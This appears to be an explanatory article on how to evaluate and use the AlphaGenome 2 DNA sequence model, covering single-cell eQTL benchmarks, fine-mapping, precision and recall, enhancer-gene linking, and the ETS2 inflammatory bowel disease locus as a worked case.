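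The AVI score makes it easy to sort a long list of variants, but it doesn't show which cells a variant acts in. A researcher could use it to shorten the list and then run AlphaGenome 2 on the remaining variants in the suspected cell types. However, the first step may discard the variants for which AlphaGenome 2 would be most useful. If a variant acts only in a rare cell type that bulk data hardly capture, AlphaGenome 1 may predict no effect, and the variant's AVI score may be low. When a locus has only a few dozen candidates, it is better to score them all with AlphaGenome 2.

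## How to test the predictions against variants with known effects

A fair test of AlphaGenome 2 requires variants with known effects in particular cell types, and few were available until recently. The largest set comes from TenK10K, the single-cell study of blood on which Gayoso and colleagues tested the model. AlphaGenome 2 found 30% of the causal variants at a cut-off where nine in ten of its calls were correct, compared with 16% for AlphaGenome 1 after fine-tuning on single-cell data.

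### Nearly two thousand donors and 28 kinds of immune cell

The TenK10K researchers sequenced the whole genomes of 1,925 people and RNA from more than 5 million of their individual blood cells. *Single-cell genetics identifies cell type-specific causal mechanisms in complex traits and diseases*, which builds on these data, reports 154,932 single-cell eQTLs for common variants across 28 immune cell types. The average is about 5,500 per cell type, with more in common cell types than in rare ones.

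Five million cells is only about 2,600 per donor. A cell type that makes up 10% of a sample has about 260 cells per person, and one that makes up 0.1% has two or three.

To get the most from such limited data, the researchers used SAIGE-QTL, described in *Efficient and accurate mixed model association tool for single-cell eQTL analysis*. It treats the RNA count in each cell as a separate observation, whereas a pseudobulk analysis first adds up the counts from each donor's cells. Because cells from one donor resemble one another, the method also has to allow for a shared donor effect, or it would treat 260 cells from one person as if they came from 260 people.

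In OneK1K, an earlier blood cohort, SAIGE-QTL found at least one eQTL for 5,894 genes, and 42% of these genes had eQTLs detected in only one of 14 cell types. TenK10K likewise detected about half of its effects in only one or a few cell types. Some of these effects are probably less specific than they look, because a study may have too few cells of a rare type to detect an effect that the type shares with a common one. A test that counts an undetected effect as no effect will therefore mark some correct predictions as wrong.

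### From an association to a causal variant

Many variants in a list of eQTLs don't affect gene expression themselves but are in linkage disequilibrium with one that does, so the list can't be used as it is to test predictions. Geneticists narrow it down by fine-mapping, which estimates the probability that each variant is causal. SuSiE is a widely used method for this.

Suppose only one variant in a region affects a gene. For each candidate, SuSiE calculates how much better the donors' expression levels fit if that variant is causal than if none is. It multiplies this by the variant's prior probability of being causal, which is the same for every variant in the original method, according to *Integration of Expression QTLs with fine mapping via SuSiE*. It then divides each result by the sum for all candidates to get the probability that the variant is causal. The numbers here are invented.

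| Variant | Fit, relative to no effect | Probability of being causal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.01 |

*Integrating single-cell sQTL mapping with deep-learning splicing prediction identifies causal variants*, a study of splicing in infected cells, defines a 95% credible set as the smallest group of variants whose probabilities add up to 0.95. In the table, that group is variants 1 and 2. SuSiE can model several causal variants in one region, and the splicing study allowed up to ten.

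People who build tests from fine-mapped eQTLs usually count a variant as causal if fine-mapping gives it a high probability, say above 0.9. They choose non-causal variants from those with a very low probability and leave out the rest.

Some of the resulting labels will be wrong. If the variants labelled causal have an average probability of 0.95, about 50 in every 1,000 are not causal, even when all the assumptions of the fine-mapping hold. A perfect model would identify only about 950 of those 1,000 as causal. Some apparent false positives may also be correct, because fine-mapping can label a causal variant as non-causal.

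The test also excludes pairs of variants that are always inherited together. Both variants fit the data equally well, so neither can reach a probability much above 0.5, however many donors the study recruits. Excluding them should matter little, because AlphaGenome 2 doesn't compare people, and a perfectly linked neighbour should not make a variant harder for it to score. But the selection also favours common variants with strong effects, since these are the ones a study of 1,925 donors can detect. I expect recall to be lower for weak effects.

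The labels used for testing should also not depend on sequence models' predictions. In the splicing study, a second round of fine-mapping gave a higher prior probability to variants with a high AI splicing score. This is a sensible way to shorten a list of candidates, but testing a similar model on the resulting labels would be circular.

### What 30% recall at 90% precision means

To calculate this measure, testers rank the variants from largest to smallest predicted effect, then calculate precision and recall as they move a cut-off down the list. Precision is the share of variants above the cut-off that are causal. Recall is the share of all causal variants that are above it. This table is for a test with 1,000 causal variants. The middle row corresponds to AlphaGenome 2's result, and the other two rows are invented to show the trade-off between precision and recall.

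| Cut-off | Causal variants called | Non-causal variants called | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 5 | 95% | 10% |
| Medium | 300 | 33 | 90% | 30% |
| Loose | 500 | 167 | 75% | 50% |

At 90% precision, AlphaGenome 2 finds 300 causal variants, misses 700 and makes 33 false calls. The fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 finds 160, misses 840 and makes about 18 false calls. Using AlphaGenome 2 would therefore be worthwhile for a laboratory that follows up every call, because it would gain 140 causal variants and waste only about 15 more experiments.

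Because the model misses 700 causal variants, a low score is weak evidence of no effect. If the test also contains 1,000 non-causal variants, 700 causal and 967 non-causal variants fall below the cut-off. A variant below the cut-off therefore still has a 42% chance of being causal, compared with 50% before scoring. Scientific American lists the same weakness among the limitations of AlphaGenome 1, which may predict no effect on expression when a variant does have one.

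The result also shows that a model's rank among other models is a poor guide to its absolute accuracy. When Avsec and colleagues published AlphaGenome 1, it matched or beat the best other models in 25 of 26 tests of variant effects. But even with fine-tuning, it missed 84% of the causal variants here.

### Why precision falls when causal variants are rarer

Precision depends on the mix of variants in the test, and the mix in a researcher's own list probably differs. If non-causal variants are ten times as common as in the test set, and the model is just as good at telling the two kinds apart, it still finds 300 of the 1,000 causal variants but makes about ten times as many false calls, so its precision is lower.

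| Non-causal variants, compared with the test set | Causal variants called | False calls | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 300 | 33 | 90% |
| 10 times as many | 300 | 333 | 47% |
| 100 times as many | 300 | 3,333 | 8% |

You can calculate these figures quickly using odds. At 90% precision, the odds that a call is right are 9 to 1. With ten times as many non-causal variants, the odds fall to 0.9 to 1, which is a precision of 47%. The fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 would also fall to 47%, since it starts from the same precision.

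The proportion of variants that are causal depends on which variants are examined. Broad Institute's *Scientists sharpen genetic maps to help pinpoint DNA changes* describes a study that tested more than 220,000 disease-associated variants with reporter assays in five cell types. Just over 13,000 of them, about 6%, significantly changed expression. That is about 16 inactive variants for each active one. Predictions with 90% precision on a test set with equal numbers of causal and non-causal variants would have about 36% precision at this ratio. Reporter assays have limitations, so the true proportion could be higher or lower than 6%.

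A stricter cut-off would restore the precision but lower recall, so shortening the list of variants first is usually better. For example, a credible set of ten variants with one causal variant has nine non-causal ones. Precision would fall from its value on an evenly split test set to about 50% in that credible set, which is good enough to decide which variant to edit first.

Testers can find the 90% cut-off only because they already know the variants' effects. A researcher with a new list of variants doesn't know them, so has to derive a cut-off from variants whose effects are known in similar cells.

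### Whether expression rises or falls

Reports of the TenK10K test give a second pair of figures, 43% for AlphaGenome 2 and 23% for the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1, but differ on what they measure. Лищук writes that the model identified more "direct" gene effects, while Newzroom dot Africa's *DeepMind says new AlphaGenome 2 predicts how single-letter DNA changes matter* (2026) uses "directional". 文婷 (2026), in *AI能从DNA锁定致病细胞了！谷歌AlphaGenome 2帮助糖尿病癌症寻找新药靶点*, explains the figures as the ability to judge whether a variant makes a gene more or less active. That matches "directional", so "direct" looks like a mistranslation.

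The figures make sense as recall, meaning the share of eQTLs that remain when testers raise the cut-off until the model gets the direction right for a fixed proportion of them. They can't be the share of all variants for which the model gets the direction right, because guessing would score 50%. AlphaGenome 1's recovery of 41% of GTEx eQTLs was measured this way, with the proportion set at 90%. If the definition is the same here, AlphaGenome 2 would give a confident direction for 430 of 1,000 eQTLs and be right about 387 of them.

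This is an easier task than finding causal variants, because the testers have already removed the variants that have no effect. It is still useful, because a drug that blocks a gene's product is unlikely to help if the risk variant lowers the gene's activity. A researcher who already trusts the fine-mapping may care more about the 43% than the 30%.

The drop from 41% on GTEx to 23% on TenK10K may mean that individual cell types are harder to predict than whole tissues. But the two tests also differ in their donors, variants and measurement noise, and the TenK10K test used a fine-tuned version of the model, so the two figures are only loosely comparable.

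### Switching enhancers off

Single-cell eQTLs test whether the model can identify variants that affect gene expression. A separate kind of test measures how well it can match an enhancer to the gene it controls, a task called enhancer–gene linking. The best evidence for these links comes from CRISPR interference (CRISPRi). Researchers attach a protein that shuts down chromatin to a version of the gene-editing protein Cas9 that can no longer cut DNA, and direct the pair to an enhancer. Then they measure which nearby genes lose activity.

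Suppose silencing an enhancer lowers the expression of gene A, 10,000 letters away, by 2% and that of gene B, 90,000 letters away, by 40%. The enhancer's target is gene B. To test a model, researchers compute a score for the link between the enhancer and each gene, then check whether gene B scores higher. They can delete or scramble the enhancer in the input and see which gene's predicted expression falls. A faster option is to compute gradients, which estimate how much a tiny change at each letter would alter a prediction, covering the whole input at once. The AlphaGenome 2 software offers gradients for inputs of about 131,000 letters or a million letters. The shorter input extends only about 65,000 letters to either side of its centre, so it would miss this enhancer if gene B were at the centre.

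*AlphaGenome Advancing Regulatory Variant Effect Prediction with a Unified DNA Sequence Model* (2025), a summary of the first model, lists CRISPRi data among its tests. Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 is the most accurate model at linking enhancers to genes. For distant enhancers, a known weakness of the first model, it outperformed both the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 and specialised single-cell models.

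The right baseline for such a test is a rule that always picks the nearest active gene. Enhancers often act on that gene, so the rule will get many links right without using the sequence. The informative cases are those where the rule fails, as with gene B.

CRISPRi data have errors too. A gene's expression may not change even if the silenced enhancer regulates it, because a second enhancer compensates or the silencing was incomplete. Expression may also fall indirectly, if the enhancer's real target helps to switch the gene on. Much of the data come from K562, the leukaemia line, so they are a narrow basis for judging links in hundreds of cell types.

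A model can correctly link an enhancer to a gene but still mispredict a variant's effect, because it can be wrong about which DNA letters in the enhancer matter. CRISPRi may not reveal this error, since it shuts down hundreds of letters or more at once and most variants change only one.

### Why a good result in blood may not carry over

TenK10K covers only blood, the tissue that researchers can measure best. Laboratories have sampled immune cells from many donors, with many assays, so AlphaGenome 2 probably predicts variant effects in them better than in most other cells. The model is most needed in the tissues where it is hardest to test, such as the brain. Its recall for a type of neuron may well be lower than 30%, but checking this would require single-cell eQTLs from the brains of a thousand or more people.

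TenK10K makes a second test possible within blood. The project also measured chromatin accessibility in 3.5 million cells from 1,042 donors and found 243,273 associations between a variant and the openness of a stretch of DNA, 60% of them specific to a cell type. Many variants that change accessibility lie in or near the stretch they affect, so these data would show how well the model predicts a variant's effect on an enhancer, separately from its ability to link the enhancer to a distant gene.

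Separating variants by their distance from the start of the gene would help explain the misses. *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* uses a set of blood eQTLs in which 68% lie more than 35,000 letters from the start of the gene and only 4% within 3,000. Many of the distant ones are probably just linked to a causal variant, which tends to be closer. Still, a single recall figure combines promoter variants, which these models handle fairly well, with distant ones, which they often miss.

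The same study fine-maps African American, Caribbean Hispanic and non-Hispanic white donors separately, because patterns of linkage differ between populations. Two variants that are always inherited together in one population may be inherited separately in another, so a more diverse cohort would give a more reliable set of known effects to test against. It would also show whether the model works equally well for people of different ancestries. Newzroom dot Africa points out that Google DeepMind has not said in its announcement or documentation how many of the cell profiles come from people of African ancestry. It also cites a review that found that over 90% of GWAS published by 2023 studied people of European descent. A sequence model should be less affected by this imbalance than an eQTL list is, but this needs testing.

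### Predicting differences between people

AlphaGenome 2 is trained on reference genomes, so its training data don't include different people's versions of the same gene. It has to infer the effect of changing a DNA letter from differences between places in one genome.

In 2023, two studies in *Nature Genetics*, one by Sasse and colleagues and one by Huang and colleagues, showed how unreliable this inference can be. The researchers tested earlier models of this type, including Enformer, on the DNA of donors whose gene expression had been measured. The models were good at predicting which genes are more active than others, but weak at predicting how the same gene's expression differs between people. For many genes, they predicted the wrong direction of the difference.

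A hypothetical gene shows how both can be true. Suppose each copy of a variant raises the gene's expression by 10, but the model predicts that each copy lowers it by 10.

| Copies of the variant | Measured expression | Predicted expression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 90 |
| 2 | 120 | 80 |

No prediction is off by more than a third. Some genes are thousands of times as active as others, so errors of this size hardly matter when the model is tested across all genes, and it looks excellent. But when it ranks people by the activity of this gene, it puts them in exactly the reverse of the correct order.

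The improvement from 23% to 43% matters here because the earlier models failed to predict the direction of effects. But a person carries many variants around each gene, and a prediction for that person has to get their combined effect right. In the reporter-assay study of 220,000 variants, 11% of the regulatory variants tested with a close neighbour interacted with it, meaning that the effect of one depended on the other. Scoring each variant alone against the reference genome misses these interactions. A researcher can instead enter a donor's own sequence, since the software accepts any DNA of a supported length. Testing one gene in one cell type for all 1,925 TenK10K donors would take 3,850 runs, two per donor, because each copy of the chromosome needs its own run.

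VariantFormer, a model from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, instead trains on people's own genomes, each paired with that person's gene expression, so it can learn directly how the same gene differs between people. But this makes linkage disequilibrium a problem again. If two variants always occur together, the model can attribute the effect to either one and still predict every donor's expression correctly. It also has little or no data on variants that few or none of its donors carry.

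Which approach is better depends on the question. A model that learns from the reference genome has the advantage when choosing a variant to edit in the laboratory, because the choice depends on knowing which of two linked variants is responsible. That matters much less when predicting a person's gene expression. The two approaches could also be combined, for example by training AlphaGenome 2 further on people's genomes.

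### When a gene loses its promoter

A more basic test, which needs no donors, is to scramble a gene's promoter in the input and check the model's prediction. A gene that loses its only promoter should lose its RNA along its whole length, because the cell no longer starts copying it. A model could fail this test by lowering the signal only near the promoter.

Such a failure would distort the scores, because the expression score for bulk data averages the signal over all of a gene's exons. For example, suppose a hypothetical gene has five exons of equal length, each with a signal of 100, and losing the promoter reduces the true signal to 2 in all of them. If the model predicts 20 for the first exon and 95 for the other four, the average is 80. The score is then −0.22 instead of −3.9, so a user would see a moderate effect even though the gene is switched off.

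Training on reference genomes makes this kind of failure plausible. Almost every active gene in the reference genome has an intact promoter, so a model can predict RNA at a distant exon from the exon's sequence and the splice sites around it. Training doesn't penalise the model for ignoring the promoter, because the data never include the same exons without one.

AlphaGenome 2 should be less prone to this fault than AlphaGenome 1 in one respect. For single-cell data, it predicts one expression value per gene, and the Google DeepMind scoring method compares that value directly, so the loss can't fade along a series of exons. Training errors are also measured for the gene as a whole, which may push the network to rely more on the promoter. The mutated sequences used in distillation are less likely to help, because the student learns to copy its teachers' predictions, including any that show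 this fault.

But the new model still learns from reference genomes in which active genes have their promoters, and a network can predict a single value from the exons' letters just as it can predict a track. For bulk RNA, the model still predicts a value at every letter and averages over exons. Scrambling the promoters of many active genes and comparing the single-value output with the bulk RNA output would show how often each one fails. A user scoring a single promoter variant can look at the bulk RNA track. If the signal drops at the first exon and recovers further along, the score probably understates the effect.

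## How to trace a disease association to a variant, a gene and a cell type

A GWAS finding points to a locus, a stretch of DNA where several linked variants are all more common among patients. To explain the association, researchers have to work out which variant is responsible, which gene it affects, in which cells, and whether it makes the gene more or less active. AlphaGenome 2 can help answer all four questions at once, because each expression score is for one variant, one gene and one condition. Google DeepMind's main demonstration uses a locus for inflammatory bowel disease (IBD), which includes Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis. Laboratory experiments had already answered the four questions for this locus.

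### Listing the candidates

If someone has fine-mapped the locus, the researcher can start with the credible set. Otherwise, the researcher usually takes the variant with the strongest association and adds every variant closely correlated with it, for example those with an r² above 0.8. Here, r² is the squared correlation between two variants across people, and it equals 1 when they always occur together. The correlations should be measured in a population like the one in the GWAS.

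The list of candidate variants has to be complete, because the model can only rank the variants that the researcher enters. If the causal variant is missing, the model will still rank a nearby variant first. Small insertions and deletions are easy to overlook, since many studies test only single-letter changes. Variants that alter a protein need a separate check, because AlphaGenome 2 predicts how genes are regulated, not how their proteins work.

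The researcher also has to note which letter of each variant is associated with the disease. The model's score compares the alternative letter with the reference letter, and the reference genome often contains the risk letter. Suppose G raises the risk, the reference genome has G, and changing it to A scores −0.18 for some gene. G then raises the gene's expression by about 20% relative to A. Someone who overlooked this would conclude that patients have too little of the gene's product when they have too much, and might look for a drug that would make the disease worse.

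### Looking for a variant that stands out

The next step is to choose cell types. For IBD, reasonable choices are macrophages (immune cells that swallow microbes and set off inflammation), T cells, B cells and the cells that line the gut. It makes sense to include some cells that probably play no part in the disease, because an effect that appears in every cell type is weak evidence of where the disease starts. Seven variants in eight cell types take 112 runs.

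The table shows invented scores for four candidates at one locus, with signs adjusted so that a positive score means the risk letter raises the signal.

| Variant | Accessibility, macrophages | Gene A, macrophages | Gene B, macrophages | Gene A, T cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.04 |

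Variant 2 is the best candidate. Its risk allele opens the surrounding DNA in macrophages and increases gene A's expression there, but barely changes that gene's expression in T cells. Variant 3 should stay on the list because it opens the DNA almost as much, and the model may have missed an effect on a distant gene.

The accessibility and expression scores come from the same network, so their agreement is reassuring but doesn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. If the model gets a binding pattern wrong, both scores can be wrong. Measurements from donors are a better check. If people with the risk letters have higher expression of gene A in their macrophages, this supports the choice of gene and the direction of effect. The same data can't show which variant is responsible, because of linkage disequilibrium.

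Sometimes no variant stands out. This is only weak evidence that the locus works in some other way, because the model misses most causal variants in single-cell tests. The causal variant may act only in a cell state that the researcher didn't try, such as macrophages during an infection, or it may affect splicing. If two variants stand out, both may contribute. The researcher can enter a sequence with both risk letters to see their predicted joint effect.

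### Choosing the experiment

Different experiments test different parts of the prediction. For variant 2, a laboratory could choose from the following.

| Question | Experiment | Result that would support the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Does the letter change the enhancer's strength? | Reporter assay in macrophages with each letter | The risk version produces more RNA |
| Does the enhancer act on gene A? | CRISPRi against the enhancer in macrophages | Gene A becomes less active |
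| Does the letter change gene A in its natural place? | Edit only that letter | Gene A changes by roughly the predicted amount |
| Is the effect specific to macrophages? | Repeat the edit in T cells | Gene A hardly changes |

Editing the single letter is the most direct test, but a 20% change in expression is hard to detect. If repeated cultures of the same cells typically differ by 20%, a laboratory needs about 16 cultures with each letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a 40% change, it needs about four with each letter. Silencing the whole enhancer usually has a larger effect than changing one letter, so it often makes sense to silence the enhancer first and edit the letter only if gene A responds.

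A cheaper test uses cells from a donor who carries both letters. Researchers measure how much of the gene's RNA comes from each copy of the chromosome. Both copies are in the same cells, so a difference between them can't come from the donor's age, diet or infections. It could still come from a linked variant on the same copy.

### The gene desert on chromosome 21

The IBD locus is at 21q22 on chromosome 21, in a gene desert, a long stretch of DNA with no protein-coding genes. Earlier studies had linked the locus to IBD and to three other inflammatory diseases, which affect the bile ducts, the spine and the large arteries, but nobody had identified the gene responsible. James Lee's group at the Francis Crick Institute explained the association in a 2024 *Nature* paper, which Alsoud (2025) summarises in *Y-ECCO Literature Review*.

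Lee's group found an enhancer in the gene desert that is active in macrophages and in monocytes, the blood cells from which many macrophages develop. People with the risk version of the locus had higher expression of *ETS2*, a gene that codes for a transcription factor. Further experiments traced the effect to the variant rs2836882. Its risk letter helps the transcription factor PU.1 bind, which strengthens the enhancer and increases *ETS2* expression.

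The variant's effect depends on the cell type because macrophages make a lot of PU.1 and most T cells make almost none. A better PU.1 binding site should therefore matter in macrophages but make little difference in T cells.

The group then used CRISPR to disable *ETS2* in human macrophages, which impaired the cells' main inflammatory functions, including releasing inflammatory signals and engulfing particles. Raising *ETS2* in resting macrophages had the opposite effect, and more *ETS2* produced more inflammation. Gene activity in the cells with raised *ETS2* closely resembled that of macrophages from the guts of people with Crohn's disease. It included higher activity of TNF, an inflammatory signal that existing IBD drugs block.

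*Major cause of inflammatory bowel disease discovered*, by O'Hare, explains that no drug specifically blocks ETS2, so the researchers tried MEK inhibitors, which doctors already use against some cancers. These drugs reduced inflammation in macrophages and in gut samples from patients. They can also harm other organs, which limits their long-term use, so the researchers began working with the medical charity LifeArc on ways to deliver them only to macrophages.

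### Seven candidates in half an hour

Google DeepMind gave AlphaGenome 2 seven candidate variants from this locus. 文婷 reports that the model picked the right one and correctly predicted the gene it affects and the type of immune cell in which it acts. Лищук describes the predicted effect as excessive activation of *ETS2* in gut macrophages, the same direction of effect that Lee's group had found.

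Lee told *Nature* that the calculation took 30 minutes, while his group's experiments took a year and a half. The 30-minute figure is plausible, because scoring seven variants in 100 conditions takes 1,400 runs, or about 23 minutes at one second per run.

However, the 30 minutes don't include training the model or the years of laboratory work behind its training data, and the result is a prediction that a laboratory would still have to test. If Lee's group had started with that prediction, it could have tested rs2836882 and *ETS2* in macrophages first, without working through the other six variants and other possible genes and cells. That might well have saved many months, but not the whole year and a half.

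### How much one success proves

A random guess would pick the right variant out of seven 14% of the time, and would rarely also get the gene and cell type right. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck if Google DeepMind tried only this locus. The locus is also a fairly hard test, because the variant is in a gene desert, so its target gene can't be right next to it, and AlphaGenome 1 was known to be weak on distant enhancers.

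But the answer had been public for two years, and the developers chose which locus to present. Suppose a model fully explains only 30% of loci. If its developers try five and present the best result, they have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of at least one success to show. With ten loci, the chance is 97%. The *ETS2* case shows that the method can work at a real disease locus, but a model that fails at most loci could produce the same example.

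Identifying the cell type was also probably easier than identifying the variant. The training data probably included measurements of open chromatin and gene expression in macrophages, which would show that the enhancer is open and *ETS2* is active there, so the model didn't have to work out the likely cell type from the DNA alone. Picking the right variant is the most impressive part of the result, because the model couldn't copy the effect of swapping one letter for another from measurements in the reference genome.

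To estimate how often the method works, someone would have to apply it to many loci with known answers and report all the results. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer-gene regulatory interactions*, a resource built on data from the ENCODE consortium, links 569 fine-mapped GWAS variants to probable causal genes and would be a suitable test set. If the model found the right variant and gene in 30% of these cases, the margin of error would be only about 4 percentage points. Testers would need separate evidence to check the cell types.

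A stricter test would use unsolved loci. Researchers could publish the model's predictions before doing the experiments, so that the answer could not have influenced the developers or the training data. The *SORL1* locus for Alzheimer's disease would be a good candidate, because a detailed analysis failed to identify the responsible variant there.

### What the DNA sequence doesn't reveal

AlphaGenome 2 reproduced the part of the 2024 study that connects a variant to a gene. The model keeps the rest of the cell fixed when it compares two DNA letters, so it can predict that *ETS2* becomes more active but not how this then affects a macrophage, such as by raising TNF or changing how the cell uses energy.

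These later steps make *ETS2* interesting as a drug target. A predicted rise in a gene's expression doesn't show that the rise causes disease, since the gene might have no role in inflammation. The model's score also doesn't show how large a rise must be to cause harm. To test this, Lee's group raised *ETS2* by different amounts and measured the response.

The group also used genetics to check that the macrophage *ETS2* pathway matters in patients. Variants associated with IBD were near genes in this pathway more often than near genes in other pathways linked to the disease. This evidence comes from many loci, so it doesn't depend on having interpreted rs2836882 correctly.

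Choosing the drug also required knowledge from outside genetics. MEK inhibitors don't act on ETS2 itself, so the DNA around the gene gives no reason to choose them. The researchers had to test them on living cells and patients' tissue, and only use in patients could reveal the side effects.

A sequence model also doesn't explain why a harmful variant is common. The Lister Institute's *James Lee’s Nature paper unveils an ancient driver of inflammatory bowel disease* (2024) reports an estimate that the inherited risk arose between 500,000 and one million years ago, and suggests that it may once have helped people fight bacterial infections. If so, a drug that suppresses the pathway might make patients more prone to infection, and a clinical trial would have to watch for this.

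### Type 2 diabetes

Google DeepMind also applied AlphaGenome 2 to type 2 diabetes. According to 文婷, the aim was to narrow down many variants and find the cells and genes involved, so that scientists can choose experiments and look for drug targets. 文婷 names no variant, gene or cell type, so this account is much weaker evidence than the *ETS2* case, where readers can compare the prediction with an experiment.

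Type 2 diabetes is nevertheless a good example of where the model could be useful, because it involves the pancreas, liver, muscle and fat, and the relevant cell type is often unclear. eQTL studies are unlikely to identify it, because living pancreatic tissue is hard to obtain. A researcher could score the same candidate variants in insulin-producing cells, liver cells and fat cells to see whether the predicted effects stand out in one cell type. The result would be a hypothesis until someone tested it in that cell type.

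### Looking up scores without running the model

Researchers don't always have to run AlphaGenome 2 themselves. Gayoso and colleagues used it to produce two sets of predictions in advance: links between enhancers and genes across hundreds of human cell types, and scores for nearly 7 million common or trait-associated variants.

These predictions are separate from Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome Atlas, which uses the first model and so distinguishes less well between cell types.

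| Resource | Model | Contents | Best used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant scores | AlphaGenome 2 | nearly 7 million common or trait-associated variants | candidates from a GWAS |
| Enhancer–gene links | AlphaGenome 2 | links in hundreds of human cell types | finding an enhancer's likely target |
| AlphaGenome Atlas | AlphaGenome 1 | all 9 billion single-letter changes | rare variants |
| ENCODE encyclopedia | ENCODE-rE2G | over 92 million links in 369 cell types and tissues | checking a link against another model |

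For a GWAS locus, the researcher can look up the candidate variants in the catalogue and build the same kind of table as before. Most of them should be there, because GWAS mainly test common variants. The researcher needs to run the model for any missing variants and for cell states that the catalogue doesn't cover, such as those of cells from their own patients.

The enhancer–gene links can then help check the target gene. If variant 2 lies in an enhancer that the resource links to gene A in macrophages, the link is consistent with the variant's predicted effect. A link alone isn't enough, because it applies to the whole enhancer rather than the single letter. A variant like variant 3, with a strong accessibility score but no clear effect on expression, becomes more interesting if its enhancer is linked to a plausible gene.

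The same link is worth looking for in the ENCODE encyclopedia, whose model, ENCODE-rE2G, also draws on measured contacts between stretches of DNA and on CRISPR experiments. The two resources aren't fully independent, because AlphaGenome 2 was also trained on ENCODE data, but they use the data differently.

The search should cover only the suspected cell type. The encyclopedia has 92 million links from 1,458 samples, an average of about 63,000 each. If each linked enhancer is 500 letters long, the enhancers in one sample cover at most about 1% of the genome, so a variant picked at random would rarely fall in one. The enhancers from all 1,458 samples together cover a much larger share, so finding a link in any one of the samples is weak evidence.

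The same applies to the variant scores. Seven million variants in 300 conditions would give 2.1 billion combinations, of which about 2,100 would be one-in-a-million results. Someone who starts with the highest scores and then looks for a matching disease will find many striking examples by chance.

The 7 million variants can also serve as the background for ranking a candidate's raw score, if the scoring formula is the same. Ranking a candidate that is already in the set requires no model runs.
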